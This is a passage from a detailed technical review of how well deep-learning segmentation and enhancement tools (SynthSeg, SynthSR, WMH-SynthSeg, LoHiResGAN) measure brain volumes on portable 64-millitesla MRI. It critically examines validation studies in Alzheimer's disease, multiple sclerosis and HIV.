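Thommana and colleagues see the most promise in clinical trials, where averages over many patients matter more than any single result. Portable scans could allow trials to include people who find a hospital scan difficult, such as the severely disabled patients in *Ultra-low-field MRI for bedside imaging of severe multiple sclerosis* (Bergsland, Burnham and colleagues, 2026). But trials usually measure whether a patient's lesions have grown or multiplied since the last scan, and this study compared different patients at a single point in time. A constant bias would cancel out between two scans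 of the same patient, but errors that depend on where the slices cut a lesion would not, because the head lies slightly differently at each visit.

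## SynthSeg, SynthSR and WMH-SynthSeg: models trained on simulated images

WMH-SynthSeg, which Thommana and colleagues tested on multiple sclerosis lesions, belongs to a family of programs whose networks are trained with only simulated scans as input. The contrast, resolution and noise of these scans are varied at random, a strategy called domain randomisation. A network trained on thousands of such varied images should also work on scans from an unfamiliar machine. If that holds for the Swoop, researchers can use it to measure brains without first collecting and labelling portable scans for training.

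### How SynthSeg makes its training images

SynthSeg divides a brain scan into its anatomical structures. *SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) started from 1,020 label maps. A label map is a 1 mm grid in which each voxel holds the name of a tissue, such as "left hippocampus", instead of a brightness. Experts drew 20 of the maps by hand, and software produced the other 1,000 from scans of young adults and of older people, some of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

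At every training step, a generator makes a new image:

1. It picks a label map at random, then rotates, stretches and smoothly warps it.
2. It draws a mean brightness for each tissue, anywhere from 0 to 255, and a spread of up to 35. Each voxel then gets a random brightness from its tissue's bell curve. The spread covers both the natural unevenness of tissue and the scanner's noise.
3. It multiplies the image by a smooth random field (a bias field), which brightens some regions and darkens others, as an uneven receiving coil would.
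4. It picks a slice direction, thickness and spacing at random, then blurs the image and discards voxels to match.
5. It resamples the result to 1 mm.

The network, a U-Net, takes this image and has to return the warped label map at the full 1 mm resolution. The correct answer is known exactly because the image was generated from the map. For the same reason, maps drawn by software are good enough. If the software traced a hippocampus badly, the simulated scan has the same misshapen hippocampus, so the image and labels still match.

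Most of the simulated images look nothing like MRI. The ventricles may be white and the cortex black, or two neighbouring tissues may be almost the same grey. To test whether more realism would help, Billot and colleagues retrained the network for each type of scan on images that imitated that scan's contrast and resolution. On average, these specialised versions had Dice scores 0.026 lower than the version trained on fully random images. This is probably because every simulation contains errors, and a network trained on a narrow range of simulated images comes to depend on them.

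### Why it should work at 64 millitesla, and where it can't

In the earlier worked example of a basic T1-weighted scan, the gap between grey and white matter took up 40% of the range from fluid to white matter at 3 tesla, but only 18% at 64 millitesla. A training set of 3-tesla scans would rarely include such a narrow gap. SynthSeg's generator produces one about a third of the time, because two brightness values drawn at random from 0 to 255 have a 33% chance of lying within 18% of the full range of each other (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). Grey matter is also brighter than white matter in half of the images. The network therefore can't rely on any tissue having a particular brightness, and has to use shape, position and any visible boundaries.

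Training on simulated images helps a model handle differences in contrast, but it does not restore information that the scanner did not record. Suppose a blurred scan is equally consistent with a hippocampus of 3.0 ml and one of 3.6 ml. A model trained to minimize average error will estimate a volume between the two, depending on which sizes were common among the training brains. It therefore tends to overestimate the volume of a shrunken hippocampus and underestimate that of a large one.

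The loss appears modest for the hippocampus, though this evidence comes from high-field scans. Billot and colleagues compared 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 controls. SynthSeg's hippocampal volumes separated the groups by 1.40 standard deviations on 1 mm T1-weighted scans and by 1.24 on FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices, where the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices. On the same FLAIR scans, the separation was 0.53 with SAMSEG, an older program that fits a statistical atlas to each scan. When Billot and colleagues made the slices thicker, accuracy fell most for thin structures such as the cortex.

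Disease causes separate errors because SynthSeg has to give every voxel one of the labels it knows. If it has no label for a blood clot, it assigns the clot to a normal structure or to the background. For this reason, Billot and colleagues pasted white matter lesions into half of the training maps. Leaving the lesions out lowered scores by 3.9 Dice points on two sets of scans of older people. Adding 1,000 training maps drawn by software to the 20 drawn by hand also helped with unusual anatomy, raising scores by 4.7 points for the 30 test subjects with the largest ventricles.

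### SynthSR: a 1 mm T1-weighted image from any scan

Much of the established software for measuring brains, such as FreeSurfer, requires a T1-weighted scan with 1 mm voxels. SynthSR creates one from whatever scan is available. *Joint super-resolution and synthesis of 1 mm isotropic MP-RAGE volumes* describes its first version, which needed retraining for each combination of contrast and resolution. Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2023) removed the need for retraining in *SynthSR* by randomising both during training.

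The input is again a simulated scan, but the target is the real 1 mm T1-weighted scan that belongs to the label map, warped in the same way. The targets came from only 20 people, aged 18 to 82, six of them with probable Alzheimer's disease. Training minimises the absolute difference in brightness at each voxel. It also minimises the errors that a second, fixed network makes when it segments the output, because a brightness error too small to notice can move the border of a faint structure a long way.

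When several brightnesses are possible at a voxel, their median has the smallest expected absolute error. So where a scan doesn't determine the anatomy, SynthSR tends to fill in a typical brain. According to Iglesias and colleagues, this makes it much less likely to invent features than generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce detail that looks real whether or not it is. A sharp edge in the output may still reveal little about the patient. *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured* (Khole, Handa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the Swoop scans of four people, SynthSR's fine detail matched a person's own 3-tesla scan no better than it matched a stranger's.

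Iglesias and colleagues tested SynthSR on 435 routine hospital scans from 41 patients who also had a real 1 mm T1-weighted scan. The table shows how well the volumes from SynthSR's images correlated with those from the real scans. The last four structures are clusters of grey matter deep in the brain.

| Structure | Slices up to 4 mm apart | 4–6 mm | Over 6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
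| Cortex | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Thalamus | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Amygdala | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Putamen | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Pallidum | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The Swoop's usual 5 mm slices fall in the table's middle column, where accuracy is already low for small structures, and portable scans are also noisier. The table may overstate the effect of slice spacing, because the three groups of scans could also differ in contrast.

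When Iglesias and colleagues took the median volume across all of a patient's scans, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for the hippocampus and from 0.60 to 0.90 for the amygdala. Different scans slice a small structure in different places, so their errors partly cancel.

### The first test on Swoop scans

The low-field version, LF-SynthSR, originally took a T1-weighted and a T2-weighted Swoop scan together, and was trained on simulated pairs that imitated those scans. Other software first aligns the two real scans. LF-SynthSR then turns them into one 1 mm T1-weighted image, which SynthSeg labels.

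The developers tested it at Massachusetts General Hospital on 11 patients with neurological symptoms who had both portable and high-field scans. They had started with 24 patients but left out five whose portable scans did not cover the whole cerebrum, three who had moved too much and five with large strokes that distorted the brain. One of the developers is a founder of Hyperfine and holds shares in it.

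They also ran older programs directly on the portable scans, without LF-SynthSR. These are the correlations with volumes from the high-field scans:

| Structure | LF-SynthSR, then SynthSeg | SAMSEG directly | FSL-FIRST directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| Cortex | 0.93 | 0.92 | – |
| White matter | 0.93 | 0.90 | – |
| Hippocampus | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Thalamus | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
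| Caudate | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Pallidum | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Amygdala | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Putamen | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

SynthSeg and FreeSurfer are missing from the last columns because neither produced a usable segmentation when run directly on the portable scans. This was expected of FreeSurfer, but SynthSeg was meant to handle any contrast and resolution, though its developers had not planned for this scanner. *PhyMRI-SR* (2026) reports the same failure at 64 millitesla and attributes it to the low signal-to-noise ratio. That study trained a separate network on portable scans instead.

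Part of the reason may be that SynthSeg's generator adds noise before it blurs the image, so the blur removes some of the noise. Averaging over a 5 mm slice reduces noise that is independent between 1 mm voxels by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. The simulated thick-slice scans therefore have less noise than the generator added, while a real Swoop scan is noisy at its own resolution.

LF-SynthSR improved the correlation between portable and high-field volumes most for the hippocampus, thalamus and caudate. It made almost no difference for large structures, where a high correlation is poor evidence that the segmentation is right. SAMSEG outlined the cortex badly on the portable scans, yet its cortical volumes still correlated at 0.92 with the high-field ones. People with bigger heads have more cortex, so even a bad outline can rank them correctly by cortical volume.

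With 11 patients, the correlations for small structures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.96 for the hippocampus and from 0.03 to 0.89 for the putamen. SynthSeg labelled the high-field scans too, which may have raised the correlations, as in the 2022 study of MIMoSA.

### WMH-SynthSeg: a generator adjusted to the scanner

*Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes* (2023) introduced WMH-SynthSeg, which labels 36 brain regions and white matter hyperintensities without first creating a new image. To suit portable scans, its developers doubled the noise and the strength of the bias field in the generator. They also made a quarter of the training images imitate the Swoop's standard scans and gave another quarter voxels of 2 to 5 mm in every direction, like other low-field scans.

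So "no retraining" means that users don't have to retrain the program, because the developers already did so after changing the simulation to cover the Swoop. This is consistent with the finding that random images work better than realistic ones. Random training helps as long as the range of simulated images includes the kind of scans the network will process, and SynthSeg's range apparently didn't include Swoop scans.

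The brightness of lesions is also no longer fully random. The generator makes lesions darker than white matter when white matter is bright in the simulated image, as on a T1-weighted scan, and brighter when white matter is dark. On high-field FLAIR scans, this rule raised the Dice score for lesions from 0.54 to 0.62. A network trained with fully random lesion brightness was not using the fact that lesions are always bright on FLAIR.

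The first low-field test covered 12 people with multiple sclerosis. Hippocampal volumes from their portable T1-weighted scans correlated at 0.89 with those from high-field scans, and lesion volumes from portable FLAIR scans correlated at 0.85. However, the reference lesion volumes came from another program, LST, which marked many false lesions between the ventricles in a separate example.

On high-field scans of 20 healthy children and adolescents, who should have no lesions, WMH-SynthSeg marked an average of 0.95 ml as lesions. An error of that size matters much more in someone with 1 ml of lesions than in someone with 20 ml.

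### Better scan settings and a memory clinic

Sorby-Adams, Guo and colleagues (2024) revised LF-SynthSR in *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of Alzheimer's disease* so that it needs only one scan, of any contrast. The earlier version had to align two blurry scans, which introduced errors. The revised version was trained on fully random simulations instead of imitations of the Swoop's scans.

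They compared the versions in 20 healthy volunteers who also had 3-tesla scans. For the hippocampus, the correlation between field strengths rose from 0.70 with the old version to 0.89 with the new one using a T1-weighted scan. The median difference in volume fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, and to 2.3% with a T2-weighted scan. However, the overlap of the whole-brain outlines got slightly worse.

Sorby-Adams and colleagues also programmed custom Swoop scans with cubic voxels of 2, 3 and 4 mm. Voxels of 3 mm or less gave better overlap with the 3-tesla segmentations than the usual 5 mm slices for the hippocampus, the ventricles and the whole brain. The improvement came from the voxels' shape rather than a smaller size, since a 3 mm cube holds 27 mm³ of tissue, about twice as much as a standard T1-weighted Swoop voxel. A hippocampus that lies nearly flat along thick horizontal slices appears in few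 of them, while 3 mm cubes divide it more finely from top to bottom. Volumes were less sensitive to voxel dimensions, with hippocampal differences under 5% at every setting.

The main group was 54 memory clinic patients, 30 with mild cognitive impairment and 24 with Alzheimer's disease. Hippocampal volumes from the portable and hospital scans correlated at 0.85, with a median difference of 2.8% and a Dice score of 0.87. The correlations were 0.99 for the ventricles, 0.97 for the whole brain and 0.82 for lesion volume.

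Whether a difference of 2.8% matters depends on the task. Sorby-Adams and colleagues cite studies in which the hippocampus was 15–25% smaller in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people, so a typical error of this size would not hide the difference between groups. But the hippocampus in such patients shrinks by only 3–5% a year, and repeat portable scans of the same patients differed by up to about 4%, so one year of decline in a single patient would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Some of the 2.8% may also be real shrinkage, since the hospital and portable scans were about seven months apart on average across the study, long enough for a loss of 2–3%.

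The study does not show that portable scans can separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people of the same age. The hippocampus was clearly smaller in the memory-clinic patients than in the comparison group, but that group was 23 people from another hospital's emergency department, all with vascular risk factors such as high blood pressure. The comparison with cognitively normal people used 1.5-tesla scans from a research archive.

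In the same 23 people, the lesion volumes that WMH-SynthSeg measured on portable scans correlated at 0.92 with those it measured on high-field scans, but at 0.81 with the volumes of lesions outlined by hand on the portable scans. MIMoSA's results in multiple sclerosis also agreed more closely with each other than with those of human raters.

### Sixteen regions from a FLAIR scan

Hospitals already need FLAIR scans to look for lesions, so measuring the whole brain from the same scan would save time. In *Detecting patterns of atrophy in cognitively impaired individuals using portable, low-field MRI*, Farnan, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026) tried this with WMH-SynthSeg in 97 people: 25 healthy volunteers, 28 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 22 with Alzheimer's disease and 22 people with vascular risk factors. The patients came from the same two hospitals and recruitment periods as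 in the 2024 study, so most are probably the same people.

| Region | Correlation between field strengths |
|---|---|
| Cortex | 0.92 |
| White matter (normal-appearing) | 0.91 |
| Amygdala | 0.89 |
| White matter hyperintensities | 0.88 |
| Hippocampus | 0.87 |
| Thalamus | 0.82 |
| Ventral diencephalon | 0.59 |

The correlation for the amygdala was much higher here than in the first test, which had 11 patients. This may be partly because the group combined healthy volunteers, who were 29 years old on average, with Alzheimer's patients, who were 71 on average. Brains that differ so much are easier to rank, which raises a correlation even if the error in each measurement stays the same.

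Percentage differences are less affected by this problem. The median difference between field strengths was 1.3% for white matter and 3.2% for the cortex, but 10.1% for the putamen, where a quarter of people had a difference of more than 18%. The Dice score was above 0.72 for every region except white matter hyperintensities, where it was 0.52. This score is well above the 0.29 that WMH-SynthSeg scored on multiple sclerosis lesions, but here the reference was the program's own high-field output.

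The cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and putamen were smaller in both patient groups than in the vascular group, and the lateral ventricles were larger. The caudate and cerebellum showed little or no difference. This pattern can't be confidently attributed to Alzheimer's disease, because the vascular group was seven or eight years younger, attended a different hospital and was scanned on an older version of the Swoop. The vascular group was also cognitively impaired, with an average score of 22 out of 30 on a standard screening test, compared with 21 in the patients with mild cognitive impairment.

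The differences in the hippocampus, amygdala and putamen remained after Farnan and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The high-field scans showed a similar pattern, so the older Swoop version is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Differences between the two hospitals' patients could still explain it, and the study had no healthy group of similar age.

Contrary to what Farnan and colleagues expected, the Alzheimer's patients had more white matter hyperintensities than the vascular group, although the vascular group had more risk factors for them. Alzheimer's disease may itself damage white matter, but the group comparison can't separate that effect from differences in age, hospital or scanner.

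### What happens to a lesion

SynthSR and WMH-SynthSeg treat lesions in opposite ways. Iglesias and colleagues trained SynthSR to remove them. They pasted the outlines of real tumours, strokes and white matter lesions from 60 patients into the label maps, so that the simulated scans contained lesions of random brightness. They then removed the lesions from the target images, so the network learned to replace abnormal patches with the tissue that would normally be there.

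Removing lesions from the image is useful for measuring brains, because programs such as FreeSurfer often fail on scans with a large tumour. It does not seem to hide shrinkage elsewhere. In 598 people with a stroke mainly on one side of the brain, the thalamus on that side measured 16% smaller than the one on the other side, in line with earlier research. Removing lesions also didn't make SynthSR any worse at separating Alzheimer's patients from controls.

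Using SynthSR's output for diagnosis would be dangerous, because a doctor who looked only at that output could see a healthy brain in a patient with a stroke. Iglesias and colleagues state that the images are not meant for diagnosis. They also show a case in which SynthSR filled in a large stroke and added a false, smooth white matter boundary, as well as grey matter inside the neighbouring ventricle. Tumours that spread gradually into healthy tissue are also a problem, because the simulated lesions come from label maps with sharp edges and never fade into the surrounding tissue.

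The developers of LF-SynthSR therefore computed a second map from the original portable scan, marking voxels whose brightness differed from the expected value by more than 1.96 standard deviations. In the two stroke patients among the 11, the largest marked area matched the stroke. If brightness followed a bell curve, about 5% of healthy voxels would also be marked, so someone has to interpret the map.

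WMH-SynthSeg gives lesions their own label, so they don't need to be filled in before measuring brain volumes. Bergsland and colleagues therefore skipped that step in their study of severely disabled patients with multiple sclerosis. But the label covers only the kinds of lesion in the training maps, and a study of patients on anti-amyloid drugs tested it on something those maps didn't include.

Anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's disease can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Patients need repeated MRI scans to catch it, which a portable scanner could make much easier. Shimony, Keefe and colleagues (2025) ran WMH-SynthSeg on Swoop scans of 23 treated patients and 19 healthy controls in *Evaluating Volumetric and White Matter Hyperintensity Lesion Measures for Low-field MRI*, a conference abstract with co-authors from Hyperfine.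 The volumes of the cortex, white matter and ventricles agreed with those from 3-tesla scans, but the hippocampus came out too small. The scanner may not be the only cause of that error, since they used FreeSurfer for the 3-tesla scans, and two programs can outline the hippocampus differently.

Four of the patients had ARIA with swelling, and WMH-SynthSeg marked only part of the swollen area. Total lesion volume didn't differ significantly between patients with and without ARIA, but four cases are too few to rule out a difference. Many older people also already have white matter hyperintensities, so a new patch of swelling can go unnoticed in the total. Comparing each patient with their own scan from before treatment would be a better test, but the abstract doesn't report such a comparison.

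## Brain volumes in the same adults at 64 millitesla and 3 tesla

In the tests of SynthSR and WMH-SynthSeg, months sometimes passed between the portable and hospital scans. Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this delay in *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*. They scanned 23 healthy adults aged 20 to 69 on two identical Swoops and one 3-tesla scanner. Each person had the 3-tesla scan and the first Swoop scan on the same day, and the second Swoop scan at another London hospital within 36 days. The raw images are public on OpenNeuro. Hyperfine staff co-authored the study.

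The researchers used SynthSeg+, a later version of SynthSeg designed for poor-quality clinical scans, to divide every scan into 98 structures without enhancing the images first. The original SynthSeg had failed on raw Swoop scans, but these segmentations looked good on inspection. Both the program and the scanner's software were newer, so it isn't clear which explains the improvement.

### Combining thick slices from three directions

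A standard T2-weighted scan in this study had voxels 1.5 mm wide and 5 mm thick. An axial scan, which cuts the head into horizontal slices, is blurry from top to bottom but sharp in the other two directions. A coronal scan is blurry from front to back, and a sagittal scan is blurry from left to right. Each direction is blurry in only one of the three scans. Software can line up the scans, resample them to 1.5 mm cubes and average them.

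The gain in resolution is easiest to see in k-space, the grid of spatial frequencies that the scanner records. Resolving 1.5 mm detail in every direction would require a full cube of frequencies. A scan with 5 mm slices covers a slab that spans the cube in two directions but only 30% of it (1.5/5) in the third. Two such slabs at right angles cover 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the cube, and three cover 1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

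The missing third lies in the corners of the cube, as Hsu, Marchetto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Morphological Brain Analysis Using Ultra Low‐Field MRI*. They combined scans in much the same way in 60 healthy adults and found no significant benefit from filling in the corners mathematically. Averaging also weakens some detail, because a frequency present in only one of the three scans enters the average at a third of its strength. But all of the added detail comes from the person in the scanner, whereas some of the detail an enhancement model adds does not.

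Averaging three scans also reduces noise by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. In Hsu and colleagues' protocol, three T2-weighted scans took about 17 minutes, compared with just under six for one, so some of the improvement comes from scanning for longer.

In *Correction to: Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, Váša, Bennallick and colleagues (2026) describe two mistakes in their original results for the combined scans. Their code had left out the axial scan, an error found after they published the code. They had also aligned the portable scans using each person's own 3-tesla scan, which was the reference in the comparison. The corrected version uses all three directions and aligns them to a standard template brain.

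The table gives medians across the 98 structures, with corrected figures for the combined scans. Concordance is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which measures whether two methods give the same number. For two sets of volumes with correlation r, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and means μ₁ and μ₂, it equals

2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

If a scanner measured every volume one standard deviation too low, the correlation would be 1 but the concordance would be 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67.

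| Portable scan | Intraclass correlation, two Swoops | Dice, two Swoops | Correlation with 3 T | Concordance with 3 T | Dice with 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2, axial | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| T2, coronal | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| T2, sagittal | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| T2, 2.2 mm cubes | – | – | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| T2, combined | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
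| T1, combined | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Combining scans taken in different directions helped most with overlap and concordance. A single scan with 2.2 mm cubic voxels had nearly the same concordance as the combined scan, although its voxels hold about as much tissue as those of a thick-slice scan. Voxel shape seems to matter a good deal, as in the memory-clinic study.

The third direction may not be worth the time. When the researchers used the 3-tesla scan for alignment, concordance was 0.89 with two directions and 0.90 with three. Hsu and colleagues likewise found that using only coronal and sagittal scans, which took about 12 minutes in total, did not significantly worsen agreement for grey matter, white matter or the hippocampus. The choice of alignment made a larger difference. Using the template instead of the 3-tesla scan lowered the three-direction concordance from 0.90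 to 0.85, and a clinic with only a Swoop would have to use the template.

### Repeating, ranking and matching

The table shows that the combined T1-weighted portable scans give very similar volumes when a person is scanned twice, and rank people in very nearly the same order as 3-tesla scans. But the volumes in millilitres differ substantially from those measured at 3 tesla.

The intraclass correlation of 0.97 slightly overstates repeatability. Váša and colleagues used the consistency form, which ignores any constant offset between the two Swoop scanners, and the participants' wide age range also raises the correlation.

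The correction gives only medians across structures, so the results for particular tissues and regions come from the original two-direction T2-weighted scans. For cortex, deep grey matter, white matter and fluid, the intraclass correlation between the two Swoops was at least 0.98, and the median Dice score ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. For individual structures, the Dice score ranged from 0.63 to 0.94.

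Volumes at 64 millitesla also correlated well with those at 3 tesla. Correlations were between 0.95 and 1.00 for the four tissues, and the lowest for any structure was 0.71, for the right amygdala. Agreement was generally better for larger structures. Dice scores between the two field strengths ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 for the tissues and from 0.53 to 0.92 for individual structures. They fell short of 1 partly because the scans were not perfectly aligned.

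The volumes themselves matched less well. Concordance was as low as 0.39 for one tissue and 0.30 for the fluid outside the cortex. The portable scans underestimated the volume of the cortex by 1.5%, deep grey matter by 3.7% and white matter by 4.4%, and overestimated fluid by 24.6%. Estimates for individual structures ranged from 26% too small to 28% too large.

Partial volume probably explains much of this, because fluid lies in thin layers and narrow spaces, so many voxels contain both fluid and brain. Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by coarsening their high-field scans to 1.5 mm before measuring them. Concordance with the portable scans rose from 0.89 to 0.94 for grey matter and from 0.63 to 0.72 for the hippocampus. Lower resolution accounts for part of the disagreement, and the rest must have other causes, such as contrast, distortion or noise.

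T1-weighted scans also had dark rims where brain meets fluid. The Swoop's T1 scan begins with a pulse that inverts the magnetisation, and fluid recovers so slowly that its magnetisation can still be negative when the scanner records the signal. In a voxel with both brain and fluid, the two signals then partly cancel, leaving a dark rim that a program can mistake for fluid. Váša and colleagues suggest that these rims lowered agreement, and note that later software removes the signal from fluid.

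A model's estimate from a scan can also be highly repeatable and still have a large error. In *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI*, Biondo, Bennallick and colleagues (2026) used the public images to test programs that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The four best combinations of program and scan type each gave nearly the same ages on both Swoops, with intraclass correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but their estimates were off by 7 to 8 years on average.

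### Nine people with HIV

Sorby‐Adams, Keo and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Low‐Field Magnetic Resonance Imaging in People With Human Immunodeficiency Virus*, scanned patients at a Boston hospital and analysed 30 of them. Nine also had a hospital scan from within a year. WMH-SynthSeg measured the FLAIR images from both scanners, with these results:

| Structure | Correlation | Difference in volume | Dice |
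|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 0.99 | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| White matter | over 0.96 | 10.9% | 0.78 |
| Ventricles | over 0.87 | under 5% | over 0.74 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | over 0.87 | under 6% | over 0.80 |
| Caudate, putamen and pallidum | 0.70 or higher | under 8% | over 0.71 |
| Thalamus and nearby structures | over 0.77 | under 14% | over 0.75 |
| White matter hyperintensities | 0.89 | 13.5% | 0.48 |

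White matter had one of the highest correlations and one of the largest differences in volume. The percentage difference is the gap between the two volumes divided by their average, regardless of which is larger. Suppose the portable scan always gives the lower value, by the same percentage. A patient with 480 ml of white matter on the hospital scan would measure about 430 ml on the portable one, and a patient with 430 ml would measure about 386 ml. The correlation would still be perfect, but if a doctor compared the first patient's old hospital scan with a new portable scan, the patient would appear to have lost 50 ml of white matter. That is about as large as the difference between the averages for healthy adults (473 ml) and people with multiple sclerosis (427 ml) on the 3-tesla scans in Bergsland and colleagues' study.

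With nine pairs, the lower correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the pallidum's correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The Dice scores may be too high because the researchers warped the hospital scans to fit the portable ones before measuring overlap, which can hide differences in shape.

This kind of bias also affects comparisons between groups scanned on different scanners. The people with HIV had less white matter than a comparison group with vascular risk factors, but, as in Farnan and colleagues' study, the comparison group came from another hospital, so the difference may not be entirely biological.

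### Enhancement, and the pull towards the average brain

An enhancement model can bring portable volumes much closer to 3-tesla ones. Islam, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes measured in ultra-low-field MRI*, tested SynthSR and their own model, LoHiResGAN, on 50 healthy adults. LoHiResGAN is a generative adversarial network that they had trained on paired scans of other people from the same cohort. SynthSeg+ then measured the 3-tesla scans, the raw T1-weighted portable scans and both kinds of enhanced image. The table shows average volumes in millilitres, with standard deviations across people:

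| Structure | 3 T | Raw portable | SynthSR | LoHiResGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 562 ± 54 | 523 ± 46 | 550 ± 49 | 556 ± 52 |
| Hippocampus | 8.60 ± 0.80 | 7.24 ± 0.89 | 9.20 ± 1.12 | 8.47 ± 0.80 |
| Thalamus | 15.3 ± 1.8 | 13.6 ± 1.6 | 14.0 ± 1.8 | 15.3 ± 1.8 |
| Pallidum | 3.53 ± 0.43 | 2.18 ± 0.46 | 3.80 ± 0.54 | 3.53 ± 0.43 |
| Lateral ventricles | 16.9 ± 8.8 | 26.1 ± 10.4 | 26.2 ± 12.8 | 16.9 ± 8.8 |

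SynthSR corrected most of the error in the cortex and pallidum but none of it in the ventricles. LoHiResGAN matched the 3-tesla averages almost exactly. A model that produced the average brain for everyone would match them just as well, so this result doesn't show whether LoHiResGAN recovers each person's anatomy.

The two possibilities can be written as one equation. Suppose a model's output for a person is

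output = average + λ × (true volume − average) + error.

The output preserves the differences between people when λ is 1 and contains none of them when λ is 0, but the average is correct in both cases.

The simplest check is whether the outputs vary less than the true volumes, as they would if λ were below 1 and the error were small. LoHiResGAN's outputs have practically the same spread as the 3-tesla volumes for all five structures. But error can offset the lost spread. With λ = 0.6 and an error of 0.8 standard deviations, the total spread is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, the correct value. Yet a shrunken hippocampus of 7.0 ml, two standard deviations below average, would be measured as 7.6 ml on average. A Bland–Altman plot would not reveal this either, because the differences show an overall trend only when one method's volumes vary more than the other's. Adversarial training also favours images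 that resemble real 3-tesla scans as a group, which may itself push the spread towards the right value.

Regressing each person's portable volume on their 3-tesla volume would estimate λ directly. Islam and colleagues published such regressions, with slopes between 0.89 and 1.12, but their numbers can't all be correct, so the slopes are not good evidence about λ. For the thalamus, their line for raw portable scans predicts 37.8 ml at the average 3-tesla volume, but the average portable measurement was 13.6 ml.

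A convincing analysis would first adjust both sets of volumes for age, sex and head size. Portable scans show head size well, so a model could reproduce some of the real differences between people by drawing a typical hippocampus for each head size, without measuring anyone's hippocampus. If the slope stayed near 1 after the adjustment, the model would be preserving individual anatomy. The test also needs people with unusual brains. Islam and colleagues studied only healthy people and warn that a model trained on healthy anatomy could miss disease. They suggest degrading high-field scans of known volume to portable quality and checking whether a model restores the right volumes. Repeat scans would not show whether a model preserves individual anatomy, because a model that always drew the same brain would be perfectly repeatable.

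Evidence on unenhanced scans is mixed. Váša and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, then looked for the person and region furthest from the norm at 3 tesla. They found a region in a 58-year-old man that also stood out on both Swoops, which is reassuring but is only one case. Hsu and colleagues found that grey matter declined less steeply with age on portable scans than on high-field ones. Random error in the volumes would add scatter without making the decline less steep, so something must be reducing the differences between younger and older brains. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the apparent border between grey and white matter shifts with field strength, by an amount that depends on age, but volume estimates pulled towards the average would produce the same pattern.

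### People too disabled for a hospital scan

Bergsland and colleagues suspected such a pull in WMH-SynthSeg. They first scanned 33 people with multiple sclerosis and 14 healthy adults on both a Swoop and a 3-tesla scanner, within 28 days, and compared WMH-SynthSeg with SIENAX, an older program that sorts voxels into tissues mainly by brightness. The average volumes of the cortex in millilitres were as follows:

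| Scanner and program | Healthy adults | Multiple sclerosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 T, FreeSurfer | 463 | 430 | 7% |
| 3 T, SIENAX | 483 | 459 | 5% |
| Swoop, WMH-SynthSeg | 457 | 419 | 9% |
| Swoop, SIENAX | 401 | 368 | 8% |

On portable scans, SIENAX measured the healthy cortex as 17% smaller than it did at 3 tesla, but it still separated the groups.

The researchers then took a Swoop to a residential home in Boston for people with severe multiple sclerosis. Many such patients stop having MRI scans because moving them to a hospital is difficult and sometimes risky. Staff used a hoist to lift the patients onto the scanner table. Of the 24 patients, 22 had usable scans. The other two could not fit properly into the head coil because of muscle stiffness. The comparison group was 16 people of similar age with less severe disease.

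The two programs now gave different results for the cortex. SIENAX measured it as 15% smaller in the severe group (308 against 362 ml), a clear difference. WMH-SynthSeg measured it as 6% smaller (380 against 404 ml), which was not significant. Bergsland and colleagues think WMH-SynthSeg probably shifts volumes towards the mean, which would hide differences between two groups that have both lost a lot of tissue.

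The paper's own figures support this explanation more for lesions than for the cortex. In the 14 healthy adults, WMH-SynthSeg measured an average of 5.7 ml of lesions on portable FLAIR scans, compared with 0.2 ml in the hand-corrected outlines. Among the 33 patients, its lesion volumes had less than half the spread of the hand-corrected ones (5.9 against 12.7 ml). Low values came out too high and the range was too narrow, as expected if the estimates were pulled towards the middle.

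Cortical volumes did not show this pattern. In the severe group, WMH-SynthSeg's volumes had a standard deviation of 37 ml, compared with 28 ml for SIENAX. WMH-SynthSeg also measured the thalamus as 14% smaller and white matter as 11% smaller in the severe group, which would be unlikely if it produced an average brain for everyone. However, it failed to segment the thalamus in five of the group's 22 patients.

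SIENAX could also be overestimating the difference. In a shrunken brain, more of the cortex lies in voxels that also contain fluid, and a program that relies on brightness may count those voxels as fluid. A 3-tesla scan would show which program was more accurate, but the severe patients didn't have one.

### How much change is detectable in one patient

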